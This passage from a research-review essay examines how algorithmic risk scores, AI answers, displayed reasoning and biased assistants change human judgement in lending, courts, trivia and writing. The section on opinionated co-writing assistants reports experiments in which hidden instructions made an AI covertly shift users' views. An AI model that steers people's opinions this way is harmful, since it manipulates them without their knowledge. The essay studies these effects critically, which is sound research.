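The loans result is more open to a different objection, that the people making decisions may have trusted the score less than the people making estimates did. Those making estimates lowered their average from 38.5% to 24.3% when they saw the score. They had to give a percentage and could earn up to a dollar for accuracy, so they had good reason to copy the one on the screen, while the people making decisions had no such reason. If the people making decisions had ignored the score, their rejection rate would have stayed the same, and it barely changed,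 from 22.1% without the score to 23.1% with it. Pairing unchanged decisions with much lower estimates would make people look more cautious even if they weren't.

Green and Chen consider this implausible, because rejections rose for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell. They argue that the score would have had to push the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. But if people had ignored the score, rejections would have risen for about half of the applicants by chance. A better reply is that applicants whose perceived risk fell furthest tended to fare better, so decision-makers must have used the score to some extent. Greater caution may well explain why rejections didn't fall, but the experiment can't show how much of the 8.3 points caution accounts for. Asking people for their own estimates after their last decision would have helped.

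Participants' own accounts don't show whether seeing scores changed their values. After making their loan decisions, they divided 100 points among four aims that a lender might have. Those who had seen scores gave 39 points to the likelihood of repayment, and the others gave it 41. Green and Chen conclude that people didn't notice the change in themselves, but people whose values hadn't changed would have answered the same way.

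It is clearer that better estimates did not produce better decisions. Without the score, 72.2% of loan decisions matched whether the borrower had repaid, compared with 70.5% with it. This is a narrow test of a programme that also aims to help poor applicants, but a risk score is supposed to contribute accurate predictions.

### Judges with aims of their own

Judges may be harder to sway than people recruited online, because they have settled views about what a sentence is for. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders statewide in 2002. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders out of jail or prison. If an offender scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's paperwork recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge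 could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below and just above the cutoff, who were similar apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation had some influence. But judges didn't lock up fewer people overall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Racial disparities did not change statewide, though sentences for Black defendants rose relative to others' in the courts that seemed to use the score most.

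Age helps explain the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more often, so their age raises their score considerably. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations as an adult added only 9. But judges have long been more lenient with young offenders, because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia adopted the score, incarceration of offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

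Judges therefore kept much of their leniency towards the young. They may have predicted reoffending well but also cared about something else, so checking their decisions only against reoffending rates could make them look bad at predicting. In the journal version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the judges' departures from the recommendations "suggestive of alternative objectives".

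The 4-point rise doesn't necessarily mean that judges' values changed either. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* summarises an argument by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that judges may not realise how much of a high score comes from the offender's age. A judge who is normally more lenient with a 19-year-old may then unintentionally punish him more severely because of his age. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29% described themselves as very familiar with the risk tool. Showing judges how many points came from age would let them correct for it.

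### Protection from blame

A judge may also follow a recommendation because it changes how much blame she would face for a mistake. Voters may blame her if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody will know if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. If she follows an official recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, she can cite it in her defense.

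*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky law that helps separate this effect from that of better prediction. Kentucky judges set bail over the phone, usually within a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points, which the officer reported as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, those with fewer than 14 points. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

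The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation. If judges respond only to predictions, their decisions should not have changed, but if a recommendation reduces blame, they should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants. Suppose a judge counts the harm of setting money bail as 2 and the blame for a crime by someone she released as 10. She will set money bail when the risk of a crime is above 20%. If the recommendation halves the blame, she will set it only when the risk is above 40%, even though her views of the defendant and of jail have not changed.

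After the change, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been using it for the first time. Albright therefore looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stopped, before and after the law. A second comparison used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Decisions there suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the line between moderate and high risk, or 30–40% of the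 starting rate there.

Albright also examined defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing predictions, but weaker evidence about blame, which Albright did not measure. Judges may instead have accepted the legislature's view of who should go free, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The direct evidence that judges worry about blame is anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

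A second Virginia tool also had an effect that is hard to explain by prediction alone. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) describes a score for sex offenders that could raise the top of the recommended sentencing range by up to 300% but never lower it. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score served as a second opinion, so judges would face less blame or feel less guilt if the offender committed another crime. Low scores may also have persuaded judges that some offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but this doesn't easily explain why sentences fell overall, because high scores should have had the opposite effect.

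If judges care about blame, they should use recommendations differently when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Their values are unlikely to have changed just for the election. But judges might get tougher on high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm, so the pattern is better evidence that judges respond to incentives than that the recommendation adds to those incentives.

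### Citing a score after deciding

Some judges seem to use risk scores mainly to defend decisions they already favour. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts. The judges cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions, particularly when heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties or public scrutiny made a decision hard to defend. Esthappan also describes earlier fieldwork in which judges in a Southern court effectively ignored scores, and court officers elsewhere adjusted the inputs until the score matched their own opinion.

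Frequent agreement with a score is poor evidence of its influence. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations, but some of them may have made up their minds first. Even then, a score can affect the outcome, because a judge who wants to detain someone but fears criticism might release him if she had no score to cite. Interviews can't show how often that happens.

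The loan officer may face similar pressure. If she approves an applicant with a score of 50% and he defaults, the file will show that she overrode the model. If fear of blame leads her to weigh a default three times as heavily as a repaid loan, she will lower her cutoff from 35% to 25%, just as she would if she cared more about the bank's losses.

Fear of blame probably doesn't explain Green and Chen's results, because their participants had no careers to protect and earned the same whatever they decided. If those participants did become more cautious about lending, they probably gave risk more weight. Research on courts since 2021 has mostly supported incentives as the explanation instead. But it has not tested Green and Chen's idea on judges, because none of these studies recorded the judges' own estimates of risk. A score also doesn't always make professionals more cautious, since the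 child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial investigated no more families with a score than without one.

An experiment could separate the two causes by showing every judge a score but entering it in the public record in only some judges' cases. A private score could still make a judge care more about risk, but she couldn't use it to defend herself.

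## How available answers affect confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Even after a loan officer has estimated an applicant's risk, and knows how much risk the bank accepts, she may pass the file to a colleague because her confidence falls short of her answering threshold. The best threshold depends on the stakes. If passing the file on neither gains nor costs anything, she should decide the case herself when her chance of being right is above

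cost of a wrong answer ÷ (cost of a wrong answer + gain from a right answer)

Suppose a right decision is worth 10 to the bank and a wrong one costs 30. The threshold for making a decision is then 75% confidence, and an officer who is 60% sure should pass the file on. An AI's output could lead her to decide anyway by raising her confidence to 80%. It could also leave her confidence at 60% but lower her threshold to 55%, perhaps because agreeing with the AI feels safer. The bank would see the same decision in both cases.

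Higher confidence does no harm if accuracy rises with it. A well-calibrated officer who feels 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. If the AI makes her more accurate, she should feel surer and pass on fewer files.

### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they picked details that online text rarely mentions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave wrong answers.

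In Study 1a, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used recorded wrong answers instead. There, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

Those two studies had no penalty for wrong answers, so people had no reason to leave a question blank rather than guess. In the next three, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so their best strategy was to answer only when they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Participants in Studies 2 and 3 chose whether to ask the AI, while in Study 4 its answer appeared beside every question without their asking.

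| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people more careful with the AI. In Study 3 they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But most of the AI's effect on declining to answer remained, and it cost participants money. The figures for Study 3 imply that paid participants with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent.

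People with the AI also got fewer questions right, so its wrong answers must have replaced some right ones. The scoring may slightly exaggerate the difference. For a question about what vehicle a character drives, the researchers accepted "a car" as well as the right answer, a Toyota Aygo. A vague guess could score a point, while the AI's more specific wrong answer, a Fiat 500, presumably could not.

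### Did the threshold move?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. They present this as one interpretation, and their confidence data suggest a simpler one. In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, people without the AI or payment rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence was about right on average. People with the AI rated theirs at 75.9 on average but got 10% right, so their confidence was far too high.

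An increase of that size could explain the results even if the threshold didn't change. Suppose confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points. The threshold must then be about 1 out of 100 for 17% of answers to fall below it when average confidence is 29.6. A threshold that low is sensible when mistakes carry no penalty. If the average rises to 75.9, fewer than 1% of answers fall below the same threshold, and the actual figure was 1%. For the paid groups, whose average confidence was 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it, the same method predicts that 2% would decline with the AI, which matches the actual figure. The close match is partly luck, because the standard deviation is a guess and real ratings can't go below 0 or above 100.

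To find out whether the threshold moved, researchers would need to compare how often equally confident people answer with and without the AI. If people who are 40% sure answer half of the time without it and 80% of the time with it, the threshold has fallen. Study 2 collected a decision and a confidence rating for every question, but the paper compares only averages. Participants also gave the ratings after they answered, and it is hard to know what a confidence rating means when the answer is "I don't know".

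A better experiment would ask everyone for a best guess and a confidence rating first, then let them choose whether to submit the guess for payment. But asking about confidence may change what people do. People with neither the AI nor payment declined 17% of the questions in Study 2 but 32% in Study 3, which had no confidence ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings had encouraged guessing.

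They list three possible reasons why people stop saying "I don't know": they trust the AI, having an answer available makes committing to one feel less risky, or the answer's fluency removes the feeling of difficulty that would make them pause. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) gives a similar account of fluency. Trust and fluency would raise people's confidence, while only the second reason would lower the confidence they need before answering.

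Some of the effect may involve neither, because the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining. A participant who didn't want to think might leave the answer blank without AI and copy the AI's answer when it was available. This is less plausible for the paid groups, who could lose money by copying, although 10 cents is a small incentive.

This distinction affects what the bank should do. An officer who trusts the model too much needs to see its error rate, ideally for cases like the one in front of her. If the model has lowered her threshold for answering, she may already know that she is unsure, and a rule about which files to pass on would help more.

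### How far film trivia resembles work

Participants may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been because the AI was usually wrong. Participants had no track record from which to learn this. Under the payment rule, someone who thinks a chatbot gets 75% of film questions right should submit its answer, because she expects to gain 5 cents. That belief would have been defensible. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their questions, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right on the others.

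The experiments therefore show how people behave when an AI is much worse than they have reason to expect. They can't show how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right, as the researchers acknowledge. In that case, we would want people to say "I don't know" less often.

A loan officer also has advantages over someone answering film trivia. She knows her field, she can open the file, and she eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. But that may take months, and the model may make most of its mistakes on unusual applications, where she has the least experience. Suppose she would have passed 100 files on to someone else, and the model is right on 95 of them. If she needs to be at least 75% sure to decide a file herself, following the model on all 100 is better than passing them all on. But if all five errors are among ten applications from people with unusual jobs,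 the model is right on only half of those, which is below the threshold, and she should still pass them on. The film experiments are most relevant to those ten files, and they suggest that she would often decide them herself unless something warned her.

### Confidence and accuracy with AI help

People can be too confident overall and still know which of their answers are more likely to be wrong. Researchers measure this ability by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings would give 50%.

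In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) compared people's actual and estimated scores on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In their first study, 246 people who used ChatGPT on every problem solved 13.0 on average and thought they had solved 16.5. For their second study, they recruited a separate comparison group and offered both groups a bonus for judging their scores accurately. The group without AI overestimated its scores by almost the same amount, although Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes the overestimate to AI.

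| | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The groups were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (62% with ChatGPT and 61% without). ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so their confidence rose about as much as their performance. In the film experiments, confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy fell. These results suggest that people become more confident when they have an AI's answer, whether or not the AI is good at the task.

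People in the first study also overestimated ChatGPT, thinking it would have solved nearly 18 problems on its own when it averaged 13.65. Some of their overconfidence may therefore have come from misjudging the AI rather than themselves. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their own scores slightly more, so general familiarity with AI does not replace knowing how well it does a particular task.

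*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) raises the concern that a novice with an AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, which makes it harder for her to judge her own ability from the quality of the work. This is plausible, but Fernandes and colleagues' participants did not seem especially prone to overestimate what they could do alone. Those in the first study thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, while the unaided group in the second study believed they had solved 13.6 and had actually solved 9.7.

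People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, which can make AI look worse for calibration than it is. In the first study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could request AI advice. Among those who requested it, the more confident planners wrote slightly less complete plans, which the researchers took as a sign that the advice disrupted calibration. In the second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and found no effect on the relationship between confidence and completeness.

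Colombatto and colleagues also conclude from the second study that advice makes people more confident in themselves. The evidence for this is thin, because average self-confidence after the task did not differ detectably between the groups with and without advice. People who began unsure ended up somewhat surer with advice than without it, but people who began confident seem to have ended up less sure with it. Advice did clearly raise confidence in the AI.

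The researchers' most useful finding for a workplace may be that people given AI advice were less likely to include important steps that the advice left out. The researchers had secretly removed three such steps from the advice for each event. People without advice included 25% of these steps in their plans, and people with advice included 18%, even though the plans made with advice were more complete overall. A loan officer given a list of an applicant's risks may likewise be less likely to think of one that the list leaves out.

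Two other experiments suggest that the effect of AI depends on what people are judging. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who had used an AI assistant predicted about as accurately as those who had not, and both groups slightly underestimated themselves. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas were their own and which came from an AI. Their confidence matched their accuracy well when they had worked without AI, but hardly at all when either the person or the AI had supplied the idea and the other had elaborated it. An officer who writes her assessments partly with AI might therefore be unreliable, months later, about which judgements were hers.

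### Seeing the AI's reasoning

Many chatbots display reasoning steps with their answers. These may be the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, or a summary of that text. Neither necessarily shows accurately how the model reached its answer.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that phrases such as "I revise that assumption" encourage people to see the system as a thinker, and so as something they could defer to. Whether they do defer then depends on whether they also think it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference, but they still recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. Their paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the experimental results so far are more mixed.

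Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and maths problems along with an AI's answers. The problems were too hard for most of them, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
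|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for people who saw an argument written after the answer fit that conclusion slightly better. But each group had only 25 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

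An explanation may help more when the reader can check it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but hardly changed their confidence. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy was almost unchanged at 49%.

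Cohen and colleagues found the reverse with verbal logic problems. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the right answer themselves 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Among people who also saw a written explanation, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the improvement was large. Readers can follow a verbal argument and notice where it fails, but they may find it harder to compare a description of a visual pattern with the picture.

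Even when people can check the steps, they miss some kinds of error more than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with the reasoning behind it, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in some of the examples. People reported an error 69% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it included an invented detail, but only 39% when it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound examples. The odds of people reporting an error were about 40% lower when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely" than when the wording was neutral.

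Everyone in Park and colleagues' experiment saw some of the AI's reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have deferred more or less without it. But people agreed less with the AI's judgement when its reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, so visible steps can sometimes reveal that an answer is unreliable. They are less useful when a fact is missing. At the bank, an AI might reason sensibly from an applicant's income to a recommendation without mentioning a second loan.

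### Illusions of understanding in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the concern about misplaced confidence to whole fields of research. They say scientists are attracted to AI because it promises to make research more productive and objective by overcoming human limitations. But they argue that it can also lead researchers to believe they understand more about the world than they do. These illusions of understanding could hide a narrowing of science towards certain methods, questions and viewpoints, so that researchers produce more papers while understanding less.

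A bank's analysts could have a similar illusion. If their model predicts defaults accurately, they may feel that they know why people default. But a model can predict well from past patterns without identifying causes, so the analysts could be badly wrong about what would happen if the bank changed its repayment schedule.

Marcoccia and colleagues cite related 2015 research on individuals, in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. But rating one's ability to explain everyday matters differs greatly from understanding a scientific result, and Fernandes and colleagues found that people overrate themselves by about as much without AI. To show that AI creates illusions of understanding in science, researchers would have to compare what scientists think they understand with what they can explain or predict, with and without AI.

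Andy Clark's view that people have always thought with tools suggests a defence of relying on AI. No scientist understands every instrument she uses, and a field can make progress as long as someone can check each part. Messeri and Crockett do not object to relying on AI in itself. In Ars Technica's *Producing more but understanding less*, Crockett calls AI "genuinely useful in my research" and expects to keep using it. But the defence also assumes that the people doing the checking notice different things. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Crockett warns that replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo progress towards including more perspectives in science. Scientists could all judge their own knowledge accurately and still neglect the same questions, so better calibration would not solve this problem.

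## Biases, opinions and ideas that people keep after the AI is gone

Suppose a loan officer spends the morning working with the bank's model, which overstates the risk for self-employed applicants. In the afternoon the system goes down, and she rejects a self-employed applicant she would have approved a month ago. She can't have copied the model's estimate, because it didn't give one. This kind of carry-over is some of the strongest evidence that AI output can change how people reason.

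It isn't quite proof, because she may only be out of practice or slow to start paying attention again. If so, she should make mistakes in both directions, about all sorts of applicants. If she is too harsh only on self-employed applicants, as the model was, she probably learned that from the model.

### Repeating a biased AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, looked for this pattern using an invented disease. Participants judged pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Some learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and others learned the opposite. An AI's verdict appeared above each picture. It was right for 50 of the 60 pictures but wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

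In the second experiment, about half of the 199 participants judged the 60 pictures with the AI and the rest judged them alone. Everyone then judged 25 more without it. The AI's users misjudged 35% of the 40/60 pictures while they had it, compared with 6% for the people working alone. Without it, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. A little under half of the AI's effect therefore remained after it was removed.

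The AI's former users seem to have picked up a rule from it and applied it to new cases. Carelessness doesn't explain their errors well, because they got only 2% of the pictures with 60% dark cells wrong. Those pictures are just as close to an even split, but the AI had judged them correctly. The second phase also included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and had never appeared with the AI. Former users classified 2.9 of the five, on average, in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the other participants.

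In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. Those who began with it misjudged 37% of the 40/60 pictures while it was on and 33% afterwards. Vicente and Matute had expected working alone first to protect people, but that group's error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI came on. About 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, so noticing was not enough to protect them.

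Error rates probably vary widely between people. In the second experiment, former users' error rates averaged 18% with a standard deviation of 31 points, which suggests that most of them made few of these errors and a minority made many. A bank checking for inherited bias would need to look at each officer's decisions, not just the branch's average.

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but the unaided phase came straight after the aided one. A later version of the task took about 14 minutes in total.

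### Replications, and whether warnings help

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments that repeated the task and tested whether a warning would stop people from acquiring the bias. The third, with 243 people, is the most useful because it included a group that never had the AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture on which the AI was always wrong.

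| Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI in the first phase, warned that AI can be biased and wrong | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The results in the first and last rows replicate the inherited bias. The evidence that the warning worked is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the second phase, the warned group did not differ significantly from the group that never had the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning worked. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, and its error rate was halfway between those of the other two groups.

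The same warning worked better in the second experiment, which had 198 participants. Those who received it made fewer errors across both phases, and their error rate without the AI was about 14%, compared with about 28% for the others. In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 7% of the problem pictures when working alone, while those who read nothing about its accuracy misjudged 19%, though chance could explain that difference. All three results favor the warning, so it probably helps somewhat. But in the first two experiments, it made no detectable difference to how people classified the evenly split pictures.

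The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still acquired its bias.

Some evidence also comes from real work. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians who had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions. Kwong and colleagues believed the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them.

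### When people and AI pass a bias back and forth

Vicente and Matute designed their AI's bias, whereas Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, let one develop from people's answers. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers labelled 65% of new sets "more sad".

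A classifier can amplify a small bias because it is trained to match people's answers, and when a picture gives little clue to the answer, the more common answer is the best guess. Suppose the answers are random except that 53% of them are "more sad". Labelling every picture "more sad" then matches 53% of the answers, and no other strategy can be expected to do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on answers like these, it labelled every picture "more sad". When they used accurate answers with the same three-point bias, the classifier's bias stayed at three points.

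Fifty new people then judged 300 sets of faces with the classifier trained on human answers. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. Before they used the AI, they had answered "more sad" 50% of the time. In the last 50 sets, 61% of their first answers were "more sad", even though they gave those answers before seeing the AI's answer to that set.

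Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with answers from other people instead of the AI. In two other groups, they misled participants about where the answers came from.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
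| Another person | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Another person | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Whether people changed an answer immediately depended mainly on what they believed about the source. The initial answers they gave later seem to have depended more on what the source had told them. So how often people defer to a source can be a poor guide to how much they learn from it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people follow AI only to save effort.

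The comparison with human partners is limited evidence that AI passes on bias more effectively than people do, because the human partners had much less bias to pass on. They answered "more sad" about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the AI. A person who answered "more sad" 65% of the time might have passed on the bias just as well. Testing this would have required human and AI partners with equal biases.

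The AI also remained part of the task throughout, so this experiment shows carry-over from one case to the next, but not after the AI is gone. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments removed the AI. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When they made the choices again without the pictures, they picked white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. A group that looked at abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no such rise.

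An accurate AI can also improve people's own judgements, at least while they are still working with it. In one task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, and working with a perfectly accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying its answers. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were about the same size relative to how people had done alone.

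Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass, from people to AI to other people. They did not train a second classifier on the more biased answers to see whether the bias kept growing. A bank could unintentionally complete the loop by training its next model on decisions that loan officers made while using the current one. Training the model on whether borrowers repaid their loans would make this less likely.

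### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Opinions can carry over too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for one side. People could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

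Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction, which are both small effects. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 makes the average person in the favourable group more positive about social media than about 59% of those who wrote alone, instead of 50%.

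Some people may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the assistant moved what people wrote by 0.38 if they finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 if they took four to six minutes. Saving effort probably explains part of that difference, although people chose their own pace. But the assistant still affected what the slower writers wrote, even though they had plenty of time to write five sentences of their own.

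Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Of those who probably agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with an AI assistant that favoured testing ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided, and their opinions shifted less. New information therefore can't be the whole explanation, though repeated suggestions may also hold people's attention better than a list read once.

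Opinions shifted even among the people, about 30%, who accepted none of the suggested text. Since they chose to reject it, they may have differed from the others to begin with. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's position, which makes their shift towards it more striking.

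The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, to account for differing starting points. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight after they had written, but neither approach reduced the shift.

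Warnings may work better when people can see that someone is trying to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. People in a debate can discount what the other side says, but someone writing her own argument with autocomplete may find it hard to tell afterwards which parts she would have thought of anyway.

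Williams-Ceci offers three explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from what they wrote, as they would infer someone else's. Or the AI's side of the argument may come to mind more easily when the survey begins. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, but all three could apply to a loan officer whose AI drafts her reports. If the AI keeps suggesting reasons for caution, she may become more cautious when she writes reports herself.

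A half-point shift matters little in one person's essay, but Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that a single biased model could sway a whole population. Errors that everyone picks up from the same assistant point in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel out as individual people's errors often do.

### Better moves in Go and chess

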